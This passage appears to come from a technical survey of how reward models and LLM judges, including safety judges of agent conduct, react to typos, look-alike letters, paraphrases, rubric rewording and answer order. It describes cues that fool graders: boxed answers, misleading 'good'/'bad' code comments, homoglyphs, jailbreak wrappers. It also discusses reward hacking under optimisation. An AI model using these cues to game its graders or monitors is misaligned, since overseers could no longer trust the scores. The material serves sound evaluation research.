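Unicode normalisation undoes only some character substitutions. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as one code point or as "e" followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalence covers characters with the same basic meaning but a different appearance, such as the wide Latin letters in Japanese text and their ordinary forms. A Cyrillic "o" is not equivalent to a Latin "o" in either sense, so normalisation doesn't change it. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) counts 36,066 look-alike pairs across different scripts and 2,645 compatibility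 pairs. Catching the cross-script pairs requires a separate table of look-alikes.

The most harmful changes may be ones that normalisation can't undo. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) found that replacing characters with wrong ones lowered models' average accuracy, but switching to wide characters did not. Unicode normalisation can't repair a wrong character or an English typo.

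Cleaning can also destroy meaning. Compatibility normalisation turns 10² into 102, which could make a correct maths answer wrong. Mapping every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter would corrupt genuine Russian words, so it is safer to change only words that mix the two alphabets. Deleting zero-width characters breaks Farsi spelling and some emojis. Di Cristofaro gives the example of the face with spiral eyes, which is two simpler emojis linked by a zero-width joiner. For code, a judge should probably receive a warning about look-alike letters instead of a silently repaired copy, since the original may not run.

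A spelling corrector could fix typos, but it would remove part of what teachers assess in an essay. It could also change an unusual name or correct a factual error that the judge should penalise.

#### Plain text

To remove layout differences, a program can convert every answer to plain text with standard spacing and no Markdown, the symbols that mark headings, lists and bold type. This stops a judge from favouring one chatbot's formatting. But it also flattens tables, and careless handling of spaces can break Python code, which depends on indentation. The conversion also removes the heading and list formatting that the judge is supposed to assess if the rubric rewards clear organisation.

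*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) gave language-model systems the same content in four document formats and found that switching formats often changed their decisions. Sending each document in a suitable format substantially reduced the errors, so plain text isn't necessarily the best common format.

When spelling or layout is only part of the grade, a developer can have one judge grade the content from a cleaned copy and another grade spelling and presentation from the original. This requires an extra model call, and the developer has to decide how much each part counts.

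### Grading more than once

Repeated grading leaves the answer unchanged, so it doesn't hide any part of the quality being graded. It reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct a judge when noise shifts its verdicts in one direction. Suppose a judge gives a clean answer a neutral verdict 80% of the time and a misspelt copy a neutral verdict 40% of the time. A majority vote over five independent runs changes these figures to about 94% and 32%. The verdicts on each version are more consistent, but the gap between the versions grows from 40 to 62 percentage points.

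Varying the conditions between runs helps more. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) has five judges grade every item under six conditions, including changes to the rubric and to the order of the answers. For spelling and layout, a developer could have the judge grade both the original and a cleaned copy, then send the item to a person if the verdicts differ. That would catch many of Llama's flips if the cleaning fixed the typos.

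The number of calls grows quickly, since five judges and six conditions mean 30 calls per item. Adding judges doesn't always improve accuracy. On Dev and colleagues' 32 agent records, the best combination of three judges was right 90.6% of the time, the same as the best single judge.

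## Reward models when prompts and answers are reworded

A reward model, unlike an LLM judge, learns its standards from answers that people preferred. If those answers share a style of wording or layout, the model can learn to reward that style. Its scores may then change when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning.

### How a surface habit gets into the reward

When developers train a reward model on pairs, they minimise the Bradley–Terry loss. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

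L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the Bradley–Terry formula from earlier. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two units, and 2.13 when it trails by two.

Training widens the reward gap between the better and worse answers, and any feature that separates them can help. Suppose that in a set of maths problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and no wrong solution does. A model that adds four points for the box gets a loss of about 0.02 on every pair without checking any calculations. The gradient that widens the gap is proportional to σ(−gap), which is 0.5 when the rewards are equal but only about 0.02 when the gap is four, so once the model has learned to look for the box, these pairs teach it little arithmetic.

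Real cues are rarely this reliable, but a reward model can still learn them. Wu and colleagues give the example of answer length, because people in many datasets choose the longer answer more often than not. They add that human judgements are expensive, so training sets are usually small, which makes such patterns easier to overfit.

### The 28 changes in reWordBench

To see whether leading reward models had learned such habits, Wu and colleagues altered the pairs in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety, and reasoning in maths and code. Their version, reWordBench, applies 28 changes in three groups:

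- Nine controlled changes follow a fixed template, such as adding quotation marks or a random web address, or putting the prompt into a simple cipher.
- Ten naturalistic changes imitate noise in real text, including paraphrases, typos, look-alike letters, and translation into Spanish and back.
- Nine targeted changes apply only to code, maths or safety. Some wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get round a chatbot's safety training.

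The tests covered ten of the highest-scoring models on RewardBench as of December 2024. Seven were classifiers, which output a number for each answer, and three were generative models, which read both answers and pick one as better. The measure was ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the better answer higher. The table shows this accuracy before and after selected changes for three of the classifiers and one generative model (Skywork-Critic).

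| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 79% → 77% | 95% → 95% |
| Prompt in cipher (Rot-13) | 91% → 66% | 92% → 68% | 79% → 60% | 95% → 86% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
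| One word deleted | 91% → 89% | 88% → 86% | 83% → 79% | 92% → 90% |
| Correct code marked "bad", wrong code "good" | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |
| Both programs marked "bad" | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 80% → 60% | 99% → 99% |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |

Among the controlled changes, quotation marks, extra spaces and web addresses lowered accuracy by no more than two points for any of the ten models. The two ciphers lowered it far more, and one classifier fell from 92% to 19% on the harder one.

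Look-alike letters lowered accuracy the most in the naturalistic group, bringing the models in the table close to the 50% expected from guessing. Typos usually lowered it much less, probably because they are far more common in training data than English words containing Cyrillic letters.

The largest drops came from targeted changes to code. When the researchers added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one, eight of the ten models preferred the wrong program more often than the correct one.

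Accuracy sometimes rose. The classifier QRM-Llama3.1-8B went from 70% to 91% when both programs carried the "bad" comments. This is also a failure of invariance, because at least a fifth of its preferences must have changed. The changes also affected how the models ranked, and the classifier that ranked first on the unaltered pairs lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes.

### Boxed answers in the maths pairs

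The maths pairs in RewardBench follow almost exactly the pattern described above. Wu and colleagues found that in every pair, the correct answer is boxed and the wrong answer appears under a heading. For example, one problem asks for angle B of a triangle inscribed in a circle, where side AB is the diameter and angle A is 14°. The correct solution ends with 76° in a box, while the wrong one ends with 90 under the heading "Answer".

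They swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model fell from over 95% to 73%, so the swap must have reversed at least 22% of its preferences. In general, the models gave a lower reward to the correct solution when it lost its box and a higher reward to the wrong one when it gained a box.

A model that scored answers only on format would have fallen from 100% to zero, so this one's scores clearly depended on the mathematics as well. The effect varied widely between models. InternLM2's accuracy rose by one point, while the four Skywork models lost between 15 and 23 points and the other five lost between 2 and 13. An artefact in Skywork's training data would produce that pattern, but the experiment didn't examine the data.

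This is strong evidence of a fault, because putting 90° in a box doesn't make it the right answer. It also means that part of the original 95% came from a quirk of the benchmark.

### Which of the changes are harmless

Nobody collected new human ratings for the altered pairs, so we can call a drop a fault only to the extent that we can safely assume people's preferences stayed the same.

The assumption is safest for look-alike letters, which readers can't tell from the originals, and for the swapped maths formats, where correctness decides which answer is better. It is also reasonable for the code comments, because a program that doesn't work is worse than one with a false comment. But that change is a deliberate trap, so the drops it causes are weak evidence about ordinary use.

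Paraphrases are less certain to preserve which answer is better. Llama-3-70B wrote them, with instructions to keep the meaning completely unchanged, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. It rewrote both answers, so it could have improved the worse one or blurred the detail that made the other better. This is most likely to matter when the two answers are close in quality. A drop of 8 to 16 points is probably too large to blame entirely on bad paraphrases, but some of it may reflect real changes in the answers' quality.

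Three of the noisier changes had to pass only the embedding-similarity filter described earlier. One converts text to speech and back, and in the researchers' example it turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark" and "sharks" into "sharps". Another deletes a random word, but no model lost more than four points from it, so its doubtful validity hardly affects the overall results.

The cipher results mainly measure how well a model decodes. They don't test invariance, because there is no human preference to preserve when most people couldn't read the encoded prompt.

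### Newer reward models

Later benchmarks make surface cues harder to rely on. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), RM-Bench pairs a stronger answer that contains a planted error with a weaker answer restyled to look more polished. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RewardBench 2 mostly asks a model to pick the best of four answers instead of two, so a random guess is right only a quarter of the time.

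In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied ten changes to RM-Bench pairs and tested 26 reward models. They measured confidence, σ(r_w − r_l), which falls when the better answer's lead shrinks, even if the ranking stays the same. To check whether an average fall could be due to chance, they randomly reversed the signs of the individual changes in confidence many times and counted how often the average fall was at least as large as the one observed.

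On the chat questions, replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 models, and translating the answers did the same for 22. Typos in the prompt affected 11 models. A meaningless web link after the prompt affected 13, although web addresses had barely changed the rankings in reWordBench. Confidence fell much less on maths and code than on chat and safety.

The results for synonyms and translation are hard to interpret, because Zang and colleagues say in one place that these changes preserve the core meaning and in another that they alter it. People might also see less difference between two answers if both are in the wrong language. Another limitation is that the test checks only for falls in confidence. Adding headings and lists raised the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by more, relative to the spread across pairs, than synonyms lowered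 it. The model passed the test for headings and lists and failed it for synonyms, but an invariant model would have responded to neither.

Rewording has less effect in some settings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models favour answers that suit a particular user, reports that the models' preferences persist when the answers are paraphrased. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reworded the instructions given to robots and asked models to score the robots' behaviour. Scores from models trained specifically to give rewards were much more stable than those from general-purpose models that accept images, and size alone didn't make a model's scores stable.

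#### Searching for a paraphrase that works

The changes so far were the same for every model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead searched for wording that would fool a particular model. Its search program finds the words whose internal representations affect the reward most, has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms or make similar small edits, and repeats this until the preference flips. The search found flips even for two models in the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

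Some of these rewrites change more than the wording. In one example, a user says that drinking makes them feel better. The better answer originally begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down". After the search, it begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The new opening is more flippant, and some raters might mark it down for that.

The paper also describes an attempt to detect and repair the flips using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, a detector using these features recognised paraphrased pairs from a safety dataset with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for a detector using the raw activity.

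A learned correction to the reward restored only 20.5% of the preferences that paraphrasing had flipped, while the model kept 93.8% of its correct preferences on unaltered pairs. The same method reversed 81.3% of the flips caused by adding stock phrases (such as a warning that the answer may be harmful), which are easier to isolate than many small changes of wording.

### Pulling the scores of paraphrases together

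Wu and colleagues' remedy acts during training. They started with answers that people had scored, had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each one, and minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the human score, ỹ is the paraphrase of answer y, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term keeps the reward close to the human score, and the second penalises any difference between the rewards of the answer and its paraphrase. If the human score is 4, the original gets 3.8 and the paraphrase 3.2, then with α = 10, the value they used, the terms are 0.04 and 3.6. Almost all the pressure is then on closing the gap.

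They compared this with ordinary data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another training example with the same human score. With augmentation, the two errors in the example would be 0.04 and 0.64, so the gap matters much less. The table shows ranking accuracy before and after the reWordBench changes for each training method.

| RewardBench subset | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty on paraphrase gap |
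|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On Chat, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy from 15.3 points to 7.9. Of that 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points came from higher accuracy on the altered pairs and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. On Safety, the drop shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8, but only because the penalized model was less accurate than the standard model on the originals. It was also less accurate on the altered pairs. Wu and colleagues point out that their training data contained no explicit safety examples.

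They argue that accuracy on the altered pairs reflects real quality better, because models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. The boxed answers support that argument for maths. The argument is less convincing for changes that people rarely meet, such as ciphers, which count towards the same average.

The penalty also helped with changes that look nothing like paraphrasing. On Chat Hard, it reduced the average drop from all the other changes from 17.1 points to 8.9. Oddly, the drop from paraphrasing itself only fell from 6.6 to 6.4. If some paraphrases in this subset changed which answer was better, training for consistency could not remove that part of the drop.

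#### Choosing and training outputs

A steadier reward model should also choose better answers. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-n. In a second test, they trained the language model on the answers chosen this way. Another model then compared the results with those from the standard reward model. The results from the reward model trained with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons.

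LLM judges often favour longer answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison on answers that differed by no more than three tokens. The win rates were 58% and 57% for best-of-n on two sets of prompts, and 52% after training. These results are modest evidence of a benefit in practice. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% can't be distinguished from an even split. The judge was Llama-3-70B, which had also written the paraphrases, and no people rated the outputs.

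### Teaching the model to call a tie

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, object that paraphrasing can alter an answer's content by accident and covers only some of the surface variation a model will meet. Their method, Crome, attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the correct verdict is a tie, however much they differ in length, tone or layout. For these pairs the loss is

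−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards. It is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ is zero, and rises to 1.13 when either answer leads by two units. To rule out a model that calls everything a tie, Crome also adds pairs in which a language model has improved or damaged one real quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy.

Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench because its data had not been released. A reward model trained with Crome, on examples written by Gemma-3-27B, scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on the altered pairs, compared with 80.6% and 60.0% for a model trained the standard way. Unlike the paraphrase penalty, Crome raised accuracy on the unaltered pairs. The gap between altered and unaltered pairs was still 17 points, compared with 21 for the standard model, so Crome improved overall accuracy more than it reduced sensitivity to wording.

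They also tried labelling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie. Despite their objection, this worked better than having no ties, but other kinds of tie worked better still. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) lists further approaches, including training on examples that break the link between a surface feature and the preferred answer, and merging several reward models into one.

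### Whether optimisation finds the weak spots

A rare error in a reward model becomes common if developers select outputs that trigger it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Two have acceptability scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and each appears 49% of the time. The third has a score of 0.4 and appears 2% of the time, but it gets the highest reward because of a surface feature.

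With these numbers, best-of-n selection first helps and then hurts. A single random answer has an average acceptability of 0.74. With four samples, the bad answer seldom appears and the average rises to 0.84. With 64 samples, it appears at least once in 73% of cases and is selected each time, so the average falls to 0.54. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same general pattern in real systems, where the gap between reward and true quality grows predictably with the strength of optimisation.

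There is good evidence that training exploits some surface features. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a reward that favoured length increased the average answer length from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the human-approved examples averaged 532. Updating the reward during training suppressed this growth. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, and identifies this as a cause of overoptimisation.

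The evidence for the sensitivities in reWordBench is less direct. Zang and colleagues trained chatbots with ten of the reward models they had tested, once on ordinary data and once with altered prompts and restyled answers. The reward models that had done worse in the tests produced chatbots that lost more quality in the altered setting, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But they had picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to inflate a correlation, and they introduced the changes themselves. The experiment shows that a sensitive reward model trains chatbots poorly in noisy conditions, but not that a chatbot would learn to exploit the sensitivity.

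Crome's best-of-n results don't show that stronger selection makes the problem worse either. Excluding ties, Crome won about 67% of comparisons against the standard reward model with both four samples and 32. Its overall win rate rose from 28% to 45% because the share of ties fell from 58% to 33%.

Training can exploit a grader's weakness only if the chatbot sometimes writes the text that triggers it. Boxes, headings, apologies and extra length all turn up in ordinary answers, so training can reinforce them. An English-language chatbot rarely writes a Cyrillic letter in the middle of a word, so look-alike letters are more likely to come from people trying to trick the grader than from training.

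Removing one weakness can also expose another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model using Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model, with a penalty for every token it wrote. The answers got shorter but became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the length penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a repair has removed a reward model's bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend optimising at least two different language models against the repaired reward, then checking the new outputs for changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

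## LLM judges when the instructions are reworded or the answers reordered

An LLM judge reads its rubric each time it grades, so the rubric's wording is an input that can change the verdict even when the answer stays the same. When a judge compares answers, their order is another such input. A careful rater would ignore both because neither carries information about quality, although people don't always do so either.

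### One safety policy in several wordings

Weng and colleagues, whose correction for jitter was described earlier, gave five LLM judges 500 records of AI agents at work and asked whether each agent's conduct was safe or unsafe under a six-rule policy. The rules covered matters such as fraud, illegal activity and sharing user data. The records came from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge, and already had human labels. Four judges were small, cheap models of the kind developers use for bulk grading. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

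Another language model reworded the policy in three ways that should leave every verdict unchanged. One example starts from a rule that an agent must not share private information without verified authorization:

- The syntax rewrite makes the sentence passive.
- The synonym rewrite says that the agent "is prohibited from disclosing" the data.
- The exception rewrite first allows sharing with verified authorization, then calls any other sharing a violation.

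All three annotators had to find six properties unchanged: how strongly the rule forbids an action, what it covers, what exceptions it allows, who has to justify an action, which verdict applies when the evidence is unclear, and how serious an action must be to count as unsafe.

The table shows each judge's jitter and its excess flip rate, which is the flip rate after a rewrite minus jitter. The last column gives the raw flip rate when the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

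| Judge | Jitter | Syntax | Synonyms | Exception first | All three rewrites | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

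GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts flip often, but mostly because of the high jitter discussed earlier rather than the wording. Subtracting jitter doesn't make its individual verdicts any more dependable.

The judge's excess was 1.1% overall, but it also differed between the benchmarks. It was 3.2% on ASSEBench, close to the 3.6% of both Haiku and DeepSeek, and −2.9% on R-Judge. A negative excess means that verdicts differed less often after a rewrite than between identical runs. The slight overcorrection for jitter described earlier may explain part of the negative result.

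GPT-5.6 Sol's −0.8% is the most encouraging result, but it comes from only 200 records. DeepSeek had the same number of records and similar jitter, and its 95% intervals for single rewrites extended three to six points on either side of the estimate. Wording could therefore still have a small effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Whether moving an exception is harmless

Moving the exception had the largest effect on Haiku and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's sensitivity recurred in later tests, with an excess of 4.1% on a third benchmark and 7.2% under a differently structured policy. In one case, an agent republished public-health material from a website, which human annotators labelled safe. DeepSeek also judged it safe in all three runs under the original policy and again after the syntax rewrite. After the synonym and exception rewrites, it answered "unsafe", and its explanations now cited the website's copyright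 terms. Whichever verdict is right, rewording the policy should not have changed whether DeepSeek took those terms into account.

It's less certain that moving a rule's exception to the front always leaves its meaning unchanged. The study also includes a rewrite that is meant to alter the policy slightly, by describing safe conduct before unsafe conduct. In the published example, this rewrite begins with an agent that verifies authorization before sharing, then says that sharing without verification is unsafe. Weng and colleagues argue that this rewrite can change the verdict on unclear evidence and the exception rewrite can't, but the two have almost the same structure and both open with what is allowed. They accept that moving an exception may draw attention to a different part of the rule, so they repeat one of their analyses without the exception rewrites.

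Gemini's and Haiku's results on the syntax rewrites are better evidence of a fault than the larger effects of moving an exception. Gemini's excess was 10.4%, the only result for an equivalent rewrite whose 95% interval lay entirely above the study's 5-point margin. Haiku's was 3.5%, also clearly above zero.

### When the policy really changes

To check that the judges weren't ignoring the rubric, the researchers also switched them from a strict policy to a lenient one. Under the strict policy, sharing user data was unsafe unless the user had authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient policy, it was unsafe only if there was clear evidence that the user had not authorized the recipient or that the disclosure caused significant harm. When in doubt, judges were supposed to answer "unsafe" under the strict policy and lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

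The judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts. Of the 516 flips across all five judges, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should.

For each of the four smaller judges, the change of policy flipped 3 to 20 times as many verdicts as the worst equivalent rewrite did, after jitter was subtracted from both. Equivalent rewrites had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. These results, which Weng and colleagues report, don't support their conclusion that judges react to real changes and to meaningless rewrites "with comparable strength".

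A narrower version of the claim, that a small change in meaning can affect a judge less than a change in layout, is more plausible. When the researchers only weakened "must not" to "should avoid", the excess flip rate was 4.9% for Haiku and −2.5% for DeepSeek, less than when they moved an exception. Even this comparison is uncertain, because nobody established how many verdicts the weaker wording should change.

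The same gap affects the switch from strict to lenient. ASSEBench has two human labels for each record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. The study calls a record clear if the labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. People's verdicts on clear records were therefore the same under both standards, yet the four smaller judges changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of these records. The judges may have overreacted by a large margin, or they may have been correct, since the researchers wrote their own policies and may have set them further apart than the standards behind the human labels. Human ratings under the two new policies would settle this.

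### A single score for stability

The study combines its results into a Policy Invariance Score between 0 and 1, where 1 is best:

score = 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U],

with any negative result raised to zero. E is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites, counted as zero if it is negative. R is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction. U is the share of a judge's flips that occur on clear records after equivalent rewrites, which the researchers call unreasonable.

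For GPT-5.4-mini, E is 0.011, R is 0.992 and U is 0.18. The three penalties inside the brackets are 0.0044, 0.0024 and 0.054, which gives a score of 0.70. For GPT-5.6 Sol, E is zero, R is 1 and U is 0.31, so the only penalty is 0.093 and the score is 0.54. GPT-5.6 Sol has no excess flips and perfect direction, so it scores lower entirely because of its higher U.

U is a share of flips, so it doesn't measure how often a judge makes this kind of error. Suppose two judges grade the same records, and both have a perfect E and R. The first flips 100 verdicts, 18 of them unreasonably, and scores 0.73. The second flips only 10, 4 of them unreasonably, and scores 0.40. If the second judge also flipped 10 more verdicts, all on ambiguous records, its score would rise to 0.70 even though it had become less stable.

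U also isn't corrected for jitter. GPT-5.6 Sol flips no more verdicts after rewording than between identical runs, so its flips on clear records may be just random variation.

U also depends on the mix of records. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's ASSEBench records were clear, compared with two thirds for Haiku and DeepSeek. Three of the study's five kinds of rewrite are meant to be equivalent. If all three judges were equally stable and their flips were spread evenly over records and rewrites, U would still be 30% for GPT-5.4-mini and 40% for the other two.

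The judges' scores look far apart mostly because of the factor of 5. Weng and colleagues chose it so that the worst result, Gemini's with every unreadable reply counted as a flip, would land near zero. That result is 0.03, and they describe the gap between it and GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70 as more than 20-fold. With a factor of 1, the judges' order would be the same, but the two scores would be 0.81 and 0.94, and all five judges would fall in the band that the study labels "robust".

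The excess flip rate on clear records only is a better guide, because it counts errors directly and subtracts jitter. The rates for GPT-5.4-mini (2.7%), Haiku (3.3%) and DeepSeek (3.7%) are too close to rank, while the rate for Gemini's readable replies was 6.5%.

How the judges rank on stability also depends on the policy, so a developer can't pick a stable judge from someone else's test of a different rubric. Under the second, differently structured policy, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges (6.1%) and Haiku had the lowest (0.5%).

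### Typos, line breaks and synonyms in the prompt

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes to judges' instructions. They put typos in five words, added three line breaks, or replaced five verbs and adjectives with synonyms. Seven judges then graded summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and generated images using the original prompt and each altered version.

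Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of an exam question. Here the graded item takes the place of the student, and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question. The probability that an item scores at least k is

1/(1 + e^−α(θ − β_k)),

where θ is the item's underlying quality, β_k is the quality at which it has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the judge separates good items from bad. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β values, but an item keeps the same θ throughout. Suppose α is 2, an item's quality is 1, and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5. The item has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If typos in the prompt raise the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%, and the model attributes the change to the prompt.

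To assess consistency, Choi and colleagues measured how much estimated quality varied among items with the same score, and averaged this over the scores for each of the four prompts. They then divided the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean. They consider a result of up to 0.1 acceptable. Most results for text were below 0.3, while those for images ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. No judge was acceptable on every criterion.

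This measure can miss large changes in verdicts, though. Suppose quality follows a standard normal curve and a judge passes everything above a cut-off. Moving the cut-off from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers the pass rate from 69% to 31%. The passed and failed groups swap spreads, so the average spread stays the same and the measure is zero, even though 38% of the verdicts changed. A high value is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many scores moved. The researchers also relied on temperature zero to make the judges deterministic, so jitter may have contributed to the differences between prompts.

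More detailed instructions often made judges more consistent. When GPT-4o rated how natural conversations were, its inconsistency fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a fuller description of the task, and to 0.01 when it also had to reason before scoring. But adding the reasoning step raised GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency on all five conversation criteria, so it doesn't help every model.

Choi and colleagues deliberately left out larger edits such as reordering the rubric. They treat a reordered rubric as a new measuring instrument that needs its own validation. That is sensible for a developer who settles on one wording and checks it against human ratings. It doesn't help two teams that word the same policy differently and want to compare their results, which is the situation the policy study addresses.

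### Scores that move while agreement stays similar

Changing the prompt can change many of a judge's scores with little effect on how often the judge agrees with people. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten LLM judges score the completeness of summaries from 1 to 5, then removed the list of valid scores from the instructions. On average, about 30% of the scores changed by one point. Yet for 439 of 495 summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with and without the list either both matched the human score or both differed from it.

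Li and colleagues conclude that their system is highly robust to prompt changes, but the count is a lenient test. If a person gives a summary 5 and the judge's score moves from 3 to 4, the summary counts as stable because neither score matches the person's. If the judge gained as many matches as it lost among the other 56 summaries, its overall agreement would not change. If all 56 changed in the same direction, agreement would move by 11 percentage points.

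A judge's average agreement with people can also be high while its individual verdicts vary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, compared three judges with human labels on 160 actions by AI agents, and all three agreed with people on 76% or 77%. But when one of them, o4-mini, ran with more randomness in its word choice, it repeated its own earlier verdict only 82% to 85% of the time. Rewording tests on such a judge would need a large correction for changes caused by randomness alone.

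#### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring method

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that simple scoring rules can inflate measured sensitivity, and that using an LLM judge instead substantially reduces the problem. For example, a program that looks for the letter B would mark "the second option" wrong, even when B is the second option. A new prompt that changes how a model phrases its answers would then seem to change its accuracy.

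Judges' verdicts have the same weakness, because a program has to extract them too. Gemini's unreadable replies in the policy study are an example. The prompt asked for the verdict in JSON, a structured data format. Many AI providers can force a model to use a set format, but the researchers didn't use this option because Gemini's setting silently returned ordinary prose. Unreadable verdicts are a problem for developers, but they need a different fix from verdicts that change with the wording.

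### Swapping the answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The test presents the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, it has picked the first position twice. The test needs no human labels, and nobody has to certify that the two inputs are equivalent, because both contain the same answers.

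Adding a position bonus to the Bradley–Terry model shows how this works. Let d be the difference in quality between answers A and B, and b the bonus for whichever comes first. The judge then picks A with probability σ(d + b) when A is first and σ(d − b) when A is second. If d is 0.5 and b is 1, these probabilities are 82% and 38%. Their average is 60%, close to the 62% it would be without the bonus. Under this model, the average is above 50% exactly when A is the better answer, however large the bonus is.

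Some disagreements between the two orders come from jitter rather than position, so the tester should subtract jitter here too. The direction of the contradictions also helps separate the two causes. If a judge contradicts itself on 40 of 200 pairs, random variation alone should make it choose the first answer both times on about 20 of them and the second answer both times on the other 20, whereas a split of 34 to 6 would be clear evidence of bias. An even split doesn't rule bias out, because a judge may favour the first position on some questions and the second on others.

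Researchers have documented position bias since the early studies of LLM judges, such as Wang, Li and colleagues' *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024), which Weng and colleagues cite. Weng and colleagues also cite a finding that even frontier models failed to keep consistent preferences in about 25% of difficult cases, but they don't say how much of this came from the order of the answers.

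In the experiment on misspelt answers, Llama-3.1-8B chose the second person listed about twice as often as the first. This may reflect position bias, but something else about the questions could also favour the second person. Swapping the names in each question and rerunning the judge would distinguish the two explanations.

### Reducing the effect of wording and order

The standard remedy for position bias is to swap the answers and average the results, which doubles the number of calls. It works best when the judge gives scores or probabilities. If the judge only names a winner and the position bonus is larger than the difference in quality, each answer wins once and the result is a tie. The ranking is no longer biased, but the judge can't separate answers that are close in quality. Four answers have 24 possible orders. Four rotations are enough to put each answer in each position once,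 although they don't balance which answers appear next to each other.

#### Several wordings, several judges

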